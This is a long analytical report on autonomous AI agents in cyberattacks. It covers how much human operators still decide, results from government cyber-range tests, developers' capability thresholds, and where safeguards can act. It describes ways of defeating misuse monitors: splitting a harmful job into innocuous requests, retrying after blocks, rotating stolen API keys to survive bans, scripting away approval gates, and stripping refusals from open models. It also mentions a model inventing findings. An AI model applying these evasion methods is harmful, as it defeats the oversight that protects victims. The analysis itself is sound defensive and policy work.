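Version 20 followed on 13 October. MITRE says that it includes "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques", and the version also added the attacks on Mexican government bodies as an AI-assisted campaign. Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* lists among the new entries "Anti-Automation Evasion" and direct and indirect prompt injection, in which a model is fed text that makes it follow an attacker's orders. These entries cover attacks on AI systems and ways around defences against automated activity, but none of them records that an agent chose the next step.

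Analysts can fill part of the gap with other catalogues. Unit 42 used both ATT&CK and ATLAS, MITRE's separate catalogue of attacks that involve AI, to describe a break-in it investigated in 2026, and labelled one step "AI-Automated Reconnaissance". A label like this identifies who carried out the step, but not who ordered it.

### What the developer and the victim can see

The company that runs the model sees the prompts, the replies, the tools the agent asked for and the time of each request. It can count requests and measure unattended runs if it recognises them as parts of one attack. Palo Alto Networks' *Crossing the Autonomy Threshold* explains that this was hard with GTG-1002, because only the individual requests were visible, not the campaign behind them.

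The developer can see less of what people do between prompts. If an agent delivers its findings at 2:00 and the approval arrives at 2:10, the operator may have studied them for all ten minutes or for only one. Anthropic doesn't explain how it estimated the time operators spent, so the times in its examples may not be the time they spent reading.

The victim sees the commands that reach its machines, the accounts that the attacker uses and the files left behind. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, describe the traces that agents left in campaigns tracked by Unit 42. Faisal reports more than ten such campaigns between July and September 2026. The agents organised their commands under section headings in every campaign, and in more than half of them the scripts also contained visible notes explaining what the agent was doing and why.

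*Hunting for Agentic Attack Artifacts* (Trent, 2026) reports that code recovered in the JadePuffer ransomware case of mid-2026 contained similar notes on why the agent was giving priority to certain databases. Sysdig, the security company that documented the case, regards such notes as typical of code written by language models and very rare in malware written by people.

Each of these signs supports a narrower conclusion than "an agent did it":

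| Sign | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Commands a second or two apart | Nobody typed them | An ordinary script |
| A different method after each failure | Something was choosing the next step | A person, or a script with a list of alternatives |
| Headings and explanatory notes in scripts | A model wrote the scripts | A person ran them |
| Files that pass findings between sessions | Several agents, or one working in turns | Notes shared by a human team |

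The signs are stronger evidence together than separately. In one campaign, an agent tried five ways of gaining higher privileges, one after another, and built its own exploit code on the victim's machine when ready-made programs failed. Few people or scripts are both that fast and that flexible. Attackers can remove some of the evidence by deleting the comments or slowing the agent down, so these signs will probably be missing when attackers are careful.

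Attackers sometimes disclose their use of AI. In the Unit 42 case, the attacker said during ransom negotiations that they had used frontier AI models and agent frameworks built for attacks, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours*. The attacker had reason to exaggerate while demanding money, but investigators also found agents running in parallel and files for passing information between sessions. The attack used more than 50 ATT&CK techniques, few of which were new.

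Traces on a victim's machines are much weaker evidence of who made the decisions. Unit 42 concluded that in the ten or so campaigns it studied, a person set the objective, provided the first access and made the strategic choices, such as telling the agent to target a payment system. The drop in the time between commands, from 23.9 seconds to 1.4, can show roughly when an agent began issuing them, but not who chose the payment system. In an attack on a US hospitality and gaming company, the agent found the names of the company's cloud storage areas and immediately went for payment and financial data. The commands would be the same whether the agent judged these the most valuable or the operator had told it beforehand to look for them.

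Neither the developer nor the victim normally sees what the operators do away from the model, and if the model runs on the attacker's own computers, the developer sees nothing. The sessions OALABS recovered from the 14-company attacker are a rare exception because they contained both his prompts and the agent's work. An investigator could calculate most of the five measures from records like these.

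## Could the remaining human part be removed?

People may stay involved in an attack because the model can't finish it without them, or because they want to. The espionage operators of 2025 had a practical reason, since Claude sometimes invented its findings. The criminals who set their own ransom demands may have done so by preference. One fairly simple kind of attack apparently no longer needs people, because by Google's account exploit_agent broke into unpatched websites without human approval. Working through one organisation's network takes many more steps, and the best evidence on whether a model can do that alone comes from tests.

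Tests can show whether a model needs human help, but not whether an operator would want to let it make the decisions. For example, a thief might still insist on choosing the victim even if an AI agent could carry out the whole theft.

### Tests with and without hints

Giving a model the same task with and without help is the most direct way to test whether it needs a person. Zhang and colleagues did this in *Cybench* (2024), using 40 tasks from four hacking competitions. In the unguided runs, the agent received only the task. In the guided runs, the researchers split the task into smaller questions for the agent to answer in order, so people had in effect done some of the planning.

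The guidance only slightly raised the share of tasks that the models completed. Without it, they solved only tasks that human teams had solved within 11 minutes, while the hardest task had taken people almost 25 hours. The models of 2024 apparently lacked skill more than direction, so an agent told where to look for a flaw might still be unable to write the exploit.

Models have since become much more skilled. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of them. AISI also estimates how long a cyber task models can complete unaided, measured by the time human experts would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the task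 length at which models succeed 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or almost sixfold per year. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months, or less than threefold per year.

When AISI used frontier models to look for setup mistakes in its own cloud systems, methods that took more human effort, such as having a person test alongside the model, gave more conclusive findings. But defenders need conclusive findings more than attackers do, because they have to decide what to fix, while an attacker can try everything that looks promising.

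### How a cyber range works

A competition puzzle tests only one of the many skills that an intrusion needs in sequence. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute moved from public puzzles to ranges because the puzzles were unrealistic and too simple, and represented defenders' monitoring poorly.

A cyber range is a simulated computer network. The evaluators set up the machines, accounts and files, and choose a final objective, such as control of the whole network. They connect an agent, give it the objective and set a budget, usually in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The agent then works without human help until it reaches the objective or runs out of budget. If the evaluators planted a route through the network, they can measure progress even in a failed run by counting the steps the agent completed.

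### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

The Last Ones was the first of AISI's ranges that any model completed. It simulates a small, weakly defended company network and has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

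A model with a three-in-ten success rate may need a person's help with very few steps, even though it can't finish most runs without that help. Suppose that all 32 steps were equally hard and that one failure ended a run. To finish 30% of its runs, the model would have to succeed at each step with probability 0.3^(1/32), or about 96%. A person who stepped in only at the failures would be needed about once in every 27 steps, but would more than triple the number of completed attacks. This calculation is only an illustration, because real steps differ in difficulty and agents can retry them.

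By May, the model needed such rescues less often. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. On the same assumptions, that implies about 98% success at each step. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, an industrial control systems range that no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts.

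AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The network had stronger security controls, and AISI planted no route for the models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models still compromised the network in every completed run.

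| Range | Model | Runs solved | Typical time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (April) | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | Budget of 100 million tokens |
| The Last Ones (May) | Newer Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| Zero Energy (December) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None |
| Zero Energy (December) | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | Median 42.6 hours, $429 |
| Zero Energy (December) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Median 15.4 hours, $168 |

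A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's best run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the five months people spent on the range went into building the test, so contrasting them with the model's five hours passing it, as some coverage did, compares two different tasks.

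The model succeeded in all twelve runs but may still fail sometimes, since a model with a 78% success rate would succeed twelve times in a row about once in twenty tries. Even so, this is far more reliable than the April results, on a network that AISI considers significantly harder.

In Zero Energy, the models also worked out the plan themselves, whereas in the 2025 espionage campaign people set the phases of the attack when they built the framework. To get in, the models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. No operator checked their findings along the way. Any false findings may have slowed them down, but didn't stop them from finishing.

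### What the evaluators did for the models

The Astra models had no human help during the runs, but the evaluators had already set the aim and picked the target, as attackers do. A setup error also gave the models a better start than intended by exposing more of the company's internal systems. The models had no login details, but Thesis9 reports that AISI regards them as having started from "assumed compromise", as if somebody had already broken in. In the campaigns that Unit 42 studied, people likewise supplied the objective and the first access. Zero Energy therefore mostly tested work that attackers had already handed to agents, on a harder network. The next version of the range will test starts from outside and inside separately.

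AISI also switched off the Astra models' cyber safeguards, so nobody had to persuade them to cooperate. The espionage operators of 2025 had to invent a cover story and split up the work before Claude would help. An ordinary user of Astra would probably have to work harder than AISI did, because in OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

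Operators who run open-weight models, which anyone can download, can avoid much of that work by removing the refusals, as BOSSAI's operator did. On The Last Ones, the best open models were about seven months behind the leading closed ones, according to the technology site The Decoder. If that gap held for harder networks, open models would reach the level of GPT-6.2 Astra around the middle of 2027. That date is a guess based on one range, and AISI didn't tune the open models for the test, which may have made the gap look larger. A full-length attempt, successful or not, cost about $85 with Claude Opus and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model.

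Being detected had no consequences for the models in either range. In The Last Ones, an agent could trigger any number of security alerts without a penalty. Zero Energy had automated controls, but no security team to notice an intruder and shut it out. A real attacker who is detected may lose months of preparation, and avoiding that loss could be a reason to have an experienced person watch the agent.

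Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of one of the two models that beat Zero Energy, suggests that the omission matters. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. Its score on evading detection barely improved, from 51% to 52%. That would be a serious weakness for a spy, but it might not matter to a thief who needs only one night in the network.

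The ranges also end when the agent has taken over the network. No model had to find a buyer, set a ransom or decide which secrets a government would want, so the results don't show whether a model could make the decisions about money that criminals have mostly kept for themselves. Zero Energy also had no users to deceive or cloud systems to enter, which removes some ways in but gives the attacker less to search.

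AISI reasonably calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since runs with a larger budget or better tools might do more. There is now strong evidence that people are no longer necessary for the technical middle of an attack on an unwatched network. The tests provide much less evidence about the beginning or end of an attack, or about networks with active defenders.

### Where a person costs the attacker most

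Operators might remove people even from tasks that people do well, if the savings were large enough. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, offers a way to think about those savings. Rodriguez and colleagues examined more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and identified seven typical kinds of attack. For each kind, they looked for the stages that required the most time, money or expertise. AI would change an attack most by making one of those stages much less demanding, whereas speeding up a stage that was already easy would change little.

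They then wrote 50 test tasks covering different stages and concluded that the models of the time were unlikely, by themselves, to give attackers a breakthrough. That conclusion is out of date, since a model can now take over a simulated company for $168. They also criticized existing tests for neglecting evasion and the work of keeping access to a network, and this criticism still applies to Zero Energy.

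In Anthropic's example of a break-in, the operator's review took at most ten minutes, so removing the approval gates would save hardly any labour, but it could save a lot of waiting. The espionage group mostly worked from nine to six. An agent that reached a gate just after six would wait about 15 hours for a ten-minute review, or about 45 hours in total if this happened at all three gates. The longest break-in and the longest data theft in Anthropic's examples took Claude only ten hours combined.

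That delay matters more to some attackers than to others. exploit_agent's operator had to act quickly, because each site stopped being a target once its owner installed the patch. Spies who hope to read a ministry's files for a year can wait until morning, so they may keep a gate even if the model becomes very reliable.

Ransom negotiations are slow for a different reason. The extortionist of August 2025 gave victims 48 to 72 hours, and an agent that answered instantly would not have made them pay sooner. A criminal with a few victims therefore gains little by automating the negotiation. With several hundred victims at once, a human negotiator would slow the operation down, and the criminal would have much more reason to automate the job.

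### How developers' thresholds use autonomy

AI developers have their own reasons to ask how much a model can do alone. Several publish frameworks that name dangerous levels of ability and the precautions that each level calls for. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, whose top level is "Critical". According to OpenAI, a model can reach it for cybersecurity in either of two ways:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them, "without human intervention".
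- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal".

Neither condition requires a model to decide by itself to attack somebody. The furniture thief who gives the agent a one-sentence instruction and goes to bed would meet the second condition if the shops were well defended and the agent's methods were new.

In the 2025 version of the framework, a model reaches the level below, "High", if it removes an obstacle to larger operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets. The two levels therefore differ more in how hard the target is and how new the attack is than in how much people do.

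By contrast, the first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2024) had separate cyber capability levels for a model that works alone and a model that helps a beginner.

| Threshold | What the model must be able to do | What people may still do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove an obstacle to larger operations, for example by automating whole attacks | Anything the model has not automated |
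| OpenAI, Critical, by exploits | Find flaws in hardened critical systems and write the exploits | Order the search and use the exploits |
| OpenAI, Critical, by whole attacks | Plan and carry out a new attack on a hardened target | State the goal |
| Google DeepMind (2024), autonomy | Fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly protected organisations | Start the attacks and use the results |
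| Google DeepMind (2024), enablement | Enable an amateur to carry out a sophisticated, severe attack | Whatever an amateur can do |

The enablement level fits most documented cases better, because it counts what a person and a model can do together. A condition based on unaided work can miss a dangerous model. For example, a model that needed one hint halfway through an attack would not meet OpenAI's second condition, read literally, even though a criminal could easily supply the hint.

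The conditions in the table are the same whether or not anybody wanted the attack. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that some developers' frameworks separate deliberate misuse from hazards that nobody intended. That distinction would put the espionage campaign and the Hugging Face breach in different categories, even if the same abilities made both possible.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High. It first said that it could not rule out a Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra, and it rated the GPT-6.2 models Critical in a document published on 17 November. AISI says its results support the Critical rating, mainly under the second condition, because the models were given only a general goal and found their own way through a hardened network. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully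 hardened targets".

The disagreement is probably about what counts as "hardened". Zero Energy followed many standard defensive practices, but nobody was guarding it, and the models started partly inside. A hardened bank would also have people watching its network. AISI's evidence is therefore stronger on autonomy than on the difficulty of the target. OpenAI has little to gain by overstating the danger at this level, since the rating brought tighter restrictions on who can use the model for security work. When a case is uncertain, wrongly rating it Critical is also safer than wrongly rating it lower.

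### Does full autonomy matter?

Some analysts think this question distracts from a more ordinary danger. Jiwon Lim's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS in spring 2026, argues that AI mainly makes existing attacks faster, cheaper and available to more people. Lim cites the security company CrowdStrike's finding that attacks by adversaries using AI rose 89% between 2024 and 2025, and adds that most used known methods. Groups of middling ability gain the most, since they can tell when a model is wrong but used to lack the staff to work at scale. Policymakers who prepare for an agent that exploits unknown flaws to attack critical infrastructure may neglect stolen passwords and slow patching.

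Lim argues that people remain central, citing the breach of nine Mexican government agencies. One person used Claude Code and ChatGPT to examine hundreds of servers but "still directed every stage of the intrusion". Claude at first refused to do reconnaissance, but the operator went from that refusal to a live attack in only 40 minutes. On this view, how much more the operator could do with AI deserves more attention than whether the attack could have run without the operator.

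Later developments have weakened parts of the argument. Lim called autonomous attacks "largely aspirational" and stressed the gap between what models did in laboratories and what attackers had. Since then, Google has reported exploit_agent, and OpenAI has released a version of the model that beat Zero Energy, though with safeguards. AISI also described the Astra models' work as original security research, which doesn't fit well with the claim that AI adds efficiency but little innovation.

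The advice about priorities has held up better. exploit_agent used a very familiar method, attacking sites that had not installed a patch. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from four companies reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. The NCSC partly agrees with Lim. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), it expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without fundamentally changing their goals. But on the day of the Zero Energy results, the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which says that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

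Distinguishing independence from expertise makes these positions easier to reconcile. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, places "reliable and independent" AI at an earlier stage of progress than "expert" AI. An agent can work independently while doing only what any competent criminal already knows how to do. Lohn also concludes that cyber conflict has too many aspects for a single answer on whether AI will favour attackers or defenders.

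Lim's contrast between autonomy and speed is therefore partly false, because removing people is one way to make familiar attacks faster and more numerous. An operator who spends ten minutes on each attack can handle at most 48 in an eight-hour day. If the agents need no operator, only money and computing power limit the number of attacks. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost in the range, $10,000 would pay for about 59 attempts, which could all run on the same night. Real networks would stop some of them, but the attacker could make them all without more staff.

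The difference between the two views matters little to a company deciding what to fix first. Patching software promptly, limiting access rights and putting barriers between parts of a network, all of which Lim recommends, also hinder an agent with no operator. The difference matters more to a company with no security staff on duty at night. An attacker who has to approve each stage may be asleep then too, whereas an agent that needs no approval can finish before the staff return. Automated defences could respond overnight, but Dave Chismon of the NCSC, whose warning Martin reports, thinks defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

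## At which stages should safeguards act?

The developer and the victim each see only part of an operation, and the police usually see nothing until someone reports a crime. Each can act only at the stages they can see.

| Stage | Who acts | What the developer can see | What the victim can see | What the police can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Operator | Sign-up details, payments, internet addresses | Misuse of its own AI account, if the operator stole one | Markets that sell accounts |
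| Setting aim and target | Operator | The victim's name, if a prompt contains it | Nothing | Little, without an informant |
| Splitting into tasks | Scaffold or lead agent | Separate requests | Scans and failed logins | Nothing |
| Approval gates | Operator | A pause, then a short reply | A lull, at most | Nothing |
| Work inside the network | Mostly agents | Requests to run tools, and the results | Logins, commands, new accounts | What the victim reports |
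| Exfiltration | Mostly agents | Data that the model reads | Large transfers | What the victim reports |
| Monetisation | Mostly the operator | Draft demands, if a model writes them | A demand for money | Demands, payments, offers of stolen data |

The developer's column applies only while the operator uses a model that the developer hosts.

### Access to the model

Developers can check a user's identity before giving them a model's full hacking ability. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that Astra had met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that a broad release would follow soon, but only a limited group of testers would get the model's full power. In November the company launched GPT-6 Cyber, which Riley (2026) describes in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* as an Astra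 model built to keep vulnerability research in scope. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program for defenders whose work overlaps with what attackers do.

Some evidence suggests that restrictions on the strongest models help. The misuse cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one involved the more capable Fable or Mythos models, and it was an attempt at distillation, which is training another model on a model's answers to copy its abilities. But the attackers may not have needed the strongest models, since many did well enough with the others.

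Verification is a small burden for an established security firm, but a bigger one for a student, a volunteer who maintains free software, or a small company that has just discovered a break-in and needs help within hours.

An identity check also shows who opened an account, and someone else may be using it. GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking thief who moved on to AI companies, had already got past such checks on other kinds of websites. According to Anthropic, the operator's bots created verified accounts on exchanges and marketplaces. In a separate scheme, victims completed a genuine identity check through a lookalike site, and the operator took over the verified session. Anthropic has also seen groups try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes, which makes verified customers targets too.

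### Setting the aim and the target

Choosing a victim is the easiest decision to hide, because the operator can make it without typing anything. The model often receives only a machine's address and a claim that the owner has agreed to a test. A developer could ask for proof, such as a contract or evidence that the user controls the system. Honest testers would find this awkward, since their contracts are often confidential and their clients' systems often run on somebody else's computers.

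A rule that requires permission does very little if nobody has to prove they have it. ARTEX, the attack platform that Mandiant described in October, began as a public tool for security testing. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that its developer said it was for authorised tests within defined limits. Attackers used it against South Korean financial institutions and took the personal information of about 67,000 people. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) adds that attack traffic may carry labels such as "authorized" or "security-scan". Some operators apparently make the same false claim of permission to the victim's systems as they make to the model.

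### Why one request can look harmless

Most filters judge a request by its content, and an operator can exploit this by splitting up the work. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) formally defines this method as dividing a harmful aim, *h*, into requests *q*₁ to *q*ₖ that achieve *h* together but not individually. A filter that checks each request for *h* will pass all of them, and each decision will be correct on the evidence available.

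Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how much this helps an attacker. They had an expert divide two harmful jobs, making a phishing kit and making a petrol bomb, into subtasks. Nine models then received the subtasks in one of three ways. A run counted as a success if the pieces it produced covered at least half of a checklist for the finished job.

| How the model received the subtasks | Success rate |
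|---|---|
| All in one prompt | 18.7% |
| One at a time, in the same conversation | 26% |
| Each in a new session that knew nothing of the others | 37.4% |

Refusals also became rarer from one row to the next, which suggests that the models' safeguards worked better when the models were given the whole job at once. The averages come from 1,080 runs and hide large differences between models. Splitting the work made no meaningful difference with GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Completing half a checklist is also a low bar, since a half-finished phishing kit may not work.

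### Watching the whole session

Separate filters on a model's inputs and outputs are now standard for frontier models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), but filters that read text can add delay and computation. The problem is worse with agents, which may take hundreds of steps in a session.

A method that uses less computing power is to monitor the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while it works. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), Alfano, Stein and colleagues describe a small program they built to do this for a model from their employer, Reflection AI. The program updates a harm score after every fragment of text, based on the conversation so far. When calibrated to flag at most 5% of benign sessions, it caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in a set of agent sessions, compared with 72.7% for a second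 language model that read the text. It reduced the model's output speed by only 0.6%, but needed an extra processor.

They also replayed old attempts to get round the model's defences. The share that succeeded fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, counting an attack as blocked if the monitor flagged it by the end of the model's response. Attackers in a replay can't adapt to the new monitor, so real attackers would probably succeed more often.

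A monitor also has to act within what *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* calls the harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to anything harmful and closes when it starts to carry out the overall goal. If the furniture thief's agent steals a password at 1:00 and begins copying customer records at 1:40, the monitor has 40 minutes. If everything before the copying could pass for a legitimate test, the window opens and closes at 1:40.

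Even a good session monitor misses an operator who starts a new session for every task. Isak and Dressman therefore propose keeping a checklist for each user. Each session adds permanent ticks for what the user obtained, such as a form that captures passwords or code that sends emails. The system flags the user when the ticks cover a chosen share of the parts needed for any known attack. It ignores the user's stated reasons, because an attacker can invent reasons more easily than he can do without the parts.

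This safeguard has drawbacks for legitimate users, because the developer keeps a long record of what each of them has made, and a professional tester's checklist will fill up just as an attacker's would. It also works only if experts have described the attack beforehand. Each checklist covers only one account, whereas the espionage group of 2025 used many.

### How retries defeat a block

Blocking a request sets an agent back very little, because the agent can rephrase and try again. If a filter stops 90% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that it stops 20 in a row is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The agent therefore has about an 88% chance of getting through at least once in 20 attempts.

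Banning the account after the first detection changes the result, because the agent gets a second attempt only if the first one worked. With one account, its chance of getting through falls to 10%. An operator can restore the odds with more accounts:

| Response to a blocked attempt | Attempts available | Chance of getting through |
|---|---|---|
| Block only, one account | 20 | 88% |
| Ban, one account | 1 | 10% |
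| Ban, 7 accounts | 7 | 52% |
| Ban, 20 accounts | 20 | 88% |

Bans also make long operations riskier. Suppose an attack needs 20 steps, each disguised so well that the monitor catches it only 10% of the time. If any detection ends the attack, the agent has only a 12% chance of completing all 20. A weak monitor can therefore be useful if the attacker has to pass it many times and can't start again.

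In practice, repeated attempts at the same goal are not independent. Alfano and colleagues tested an automated attacker on 100 harmful goals, against defences that stayed the same however often it tried. It achieved 50% of the goals within 30 queries each and 84% within 256. If every query had had the same independent chance of success, 50% after 30 queries would imply more than 99% after 256. Some goals were evidently much harder than others, so the simple formula exaggerates how much repeated attempts help with those goals. Still, an 84% success rate for the attacker is a poor result for a defence that never bans anyone.

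Honest users are also more likely to be flagged the more sessions they have. If a monitor flags 5% of benign sessions at random, a user with 20 benign sessions has a 64% chance of at least one flag. If one session in a thousand belongs to an attacker, a monitor that catches every attack will still flag about 50 benign sessions for each attacker's session. Alfano and colleagues deliberately used difficult benign sessions, so most programmers would see fewer false alarms, though security professionals might see more. With a 5% false alarm rate, a developer can't sensibly ban people after one flag, so it needs milder responses, such as blocking one tool, asking for verification or having staff read the session.

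### Approval gates

The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign paused their agents at three points to approve their work. In principle, the model's developer could have applied safeguards at the same points, but these pauses look very ordinary from outside. The agent reports, and a few minutes later a short message tells it to continue, which is also how programmers routinely approve their agents' work.

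A developer could pause the session until its own staff had read the report, or make users verify themselves again before an agent uses passwords it has found. Either would slow down legitimate tests. The operator also controls the scaffold that contains the gate, so he can remove the gate or write a script that always answers yes. Anthropic described no fixed gates in any of the five intrusion campaigns of 2026 that it reported, so a safeguard at this stage would have had few points at which to act.

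### Patching before the break-in

An agent still needs a way in, and the victim can close many possible entry points without knowing that the attacker exists. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published by the UK's NCSC in November 2026, gives advice on attacks by public agent frameworks. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports its main conclusion, that good security practice can prevent "nearly everything the NCSC has seen". The attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, but an agent can find in minutes a forgotten key or an unprotected interface that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

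The agency bases its view on the attacks it knows about. It says that current frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, so quieter attacks may be missing from its evidence. It was also describing what attackers did in the autumn of 2026, and AISI's Zero Energy results showed a week later that the best models can do more.

Good practice is also becoming more work. In The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, tells organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates as AI finds flaws faster. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that by November major suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand in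 a month. Somebody has to test and install those updates, and some of them interrupt systems in use.

Delaying updates is also more dangerous now that frameworks like exploit_agent can use a patch to work out how to break into systems that haven't installed it. An organisation that installs updates once a month gives attackers several weeks to do this.

### Inside the network

Once an attacker is inside a network, the victim can see more of the attack than anyone else. The FBI lists three signs of an agent at work: fast decisions, rapid changes to requests that have failed, and the use of newly discovered credentials. Monitoring software can look for all three, such as when somebody tries a stolen password on another machine within seconds.

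Fast attacks also leave defenders less time to think. The FBI says some ARTEX intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. In one of Anthropic's cases, the ShinyHunters group took about three hours to get from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems.

The FBI therefore wants organisations to contain such attacks automatically, according to Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*. Software might cut a suspicious computer off from the network without waiting for permission. The defender then gives up human approval for the same reason as the attacker, because waiting takes too long. Employees bear the consequences when the software is wrong. A false alarm that disconnects a laptop is a nuisance, but one that disconnects a hospital's patient records could do more harm than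 many intrusions, so organisations have to decide in advance which machines the software may isolate.

Lists of known attackers' addresses are of limited help. The FBI published 102 internet addresses in December but warned that cloud companies reassign them, so an address from an old attack may now belong to somebody harmless. Attackers find it harder to change their behaviour than their addresses, though an operator who has time can slow the agent down.

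A developer that hosts the model can also act at this stage. Guru and colleagues say that Anthropic's most capable models have safeguards that block prohibited activity in real time, such as ransomware development and mass data exfiltration. They are also working on signals to detect an agent that carries out many steps by itself or decides where to move next. Lateral movement is better evidence of a real attack than a scan is, because fewer people have an innocent reason for it, but it isn't proof, since hired testers do it too.

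### Exfiltration

An organization's last chance to limit the damage often comes when the attacker copies data out of its network. The organization can cap how much an account may download, watch for unusually large transfers and delete records it no longer needs. A strict cap will interrupt ordinary work, because backups and moves to a new supplier also involve large transfers, but a loose one will let a patient attacker take the records in small portions.

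A developer's block at this stage can miss the theft or come after some records have been taken. If the model reads the stolen records itself, they pass through the developer's servers, where a monitor can recognise them. By then the records have already left the victim's network, so stopping the session only prevents further copying. If the operator instead has the model write a download script and runs it separately, the developer never sees the data. It sees only one request for a script that copies files, which thousands of programmers also ask for.

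### Payment and resale

People still make most of the decisions about money, and money leaves records. Police can trace payments, ask exchanges to freeze accounts and take down sites that sell stolen data. According to Anthropic, one attacker in the ShinyHunters case claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that he had also broken into and extorted. Whoever paid the rewards presumably has some record of where the money went.

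Potential victims can also add a safeguard by having a person approve payments, which Constantin reports the FBI wants. An agent that has taken over an accountant's email could then request a transfer but not complete it. Approval adds some time to each payment a legitimate business makes, and it works only if the person checks the request through a channel other than that email account.

Freezing a payment doesn't recover stolen data, and the attacker may publish customers' records if the victim can't pay. Criminals can also prepare for frozen accounts, as GTG-50020 did by keeping a stock of verified accounts for later use. In frauds where software collects small payments automatically, each transaction may be too small to stand out.

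Low costs make this kind of pressure less effective. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost in Zero Energy was $168 an attempt. At that rate, a criminal who succeeds once in a hundred tries needs a payment of $16,800 to cover the model's fees. The ransom demands of August 2025 began at $75,000. The police would have to stop a very large share of payments before such attacks lost money, although fear of arrest may deter some people sooner.

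### Stolen keys

Most of the developer's safeguards assume that an account belongs to the person using it. That assumption is wrong when someone uses a stolen API key, a code that lets software use a model and charge the use to an account. Anthropic writes that a thief can sell the key, use computing power that somebody else pays for, and conceal their identity, because the activity appears under the owner's name.

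The French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, rotating among them so that the traffic blended in with the owners' own. ShinyHunters operators used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. GTG-50020's system switched to a victim's keys automatically when it obtained them. In all these cases, the keys were stolen from Anthropic's customers, not from Anthropic itself.

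In the retry calculation, each stolen key counts as another account. With twenty keys, the agent's chance of getting through returns to 88%, even if the developer bans each account at the first detection. Each ban also affects an innocent company, whose own products may stop working until it installs a new key. This gives the developer a reason to delay bans that it should make quickly.

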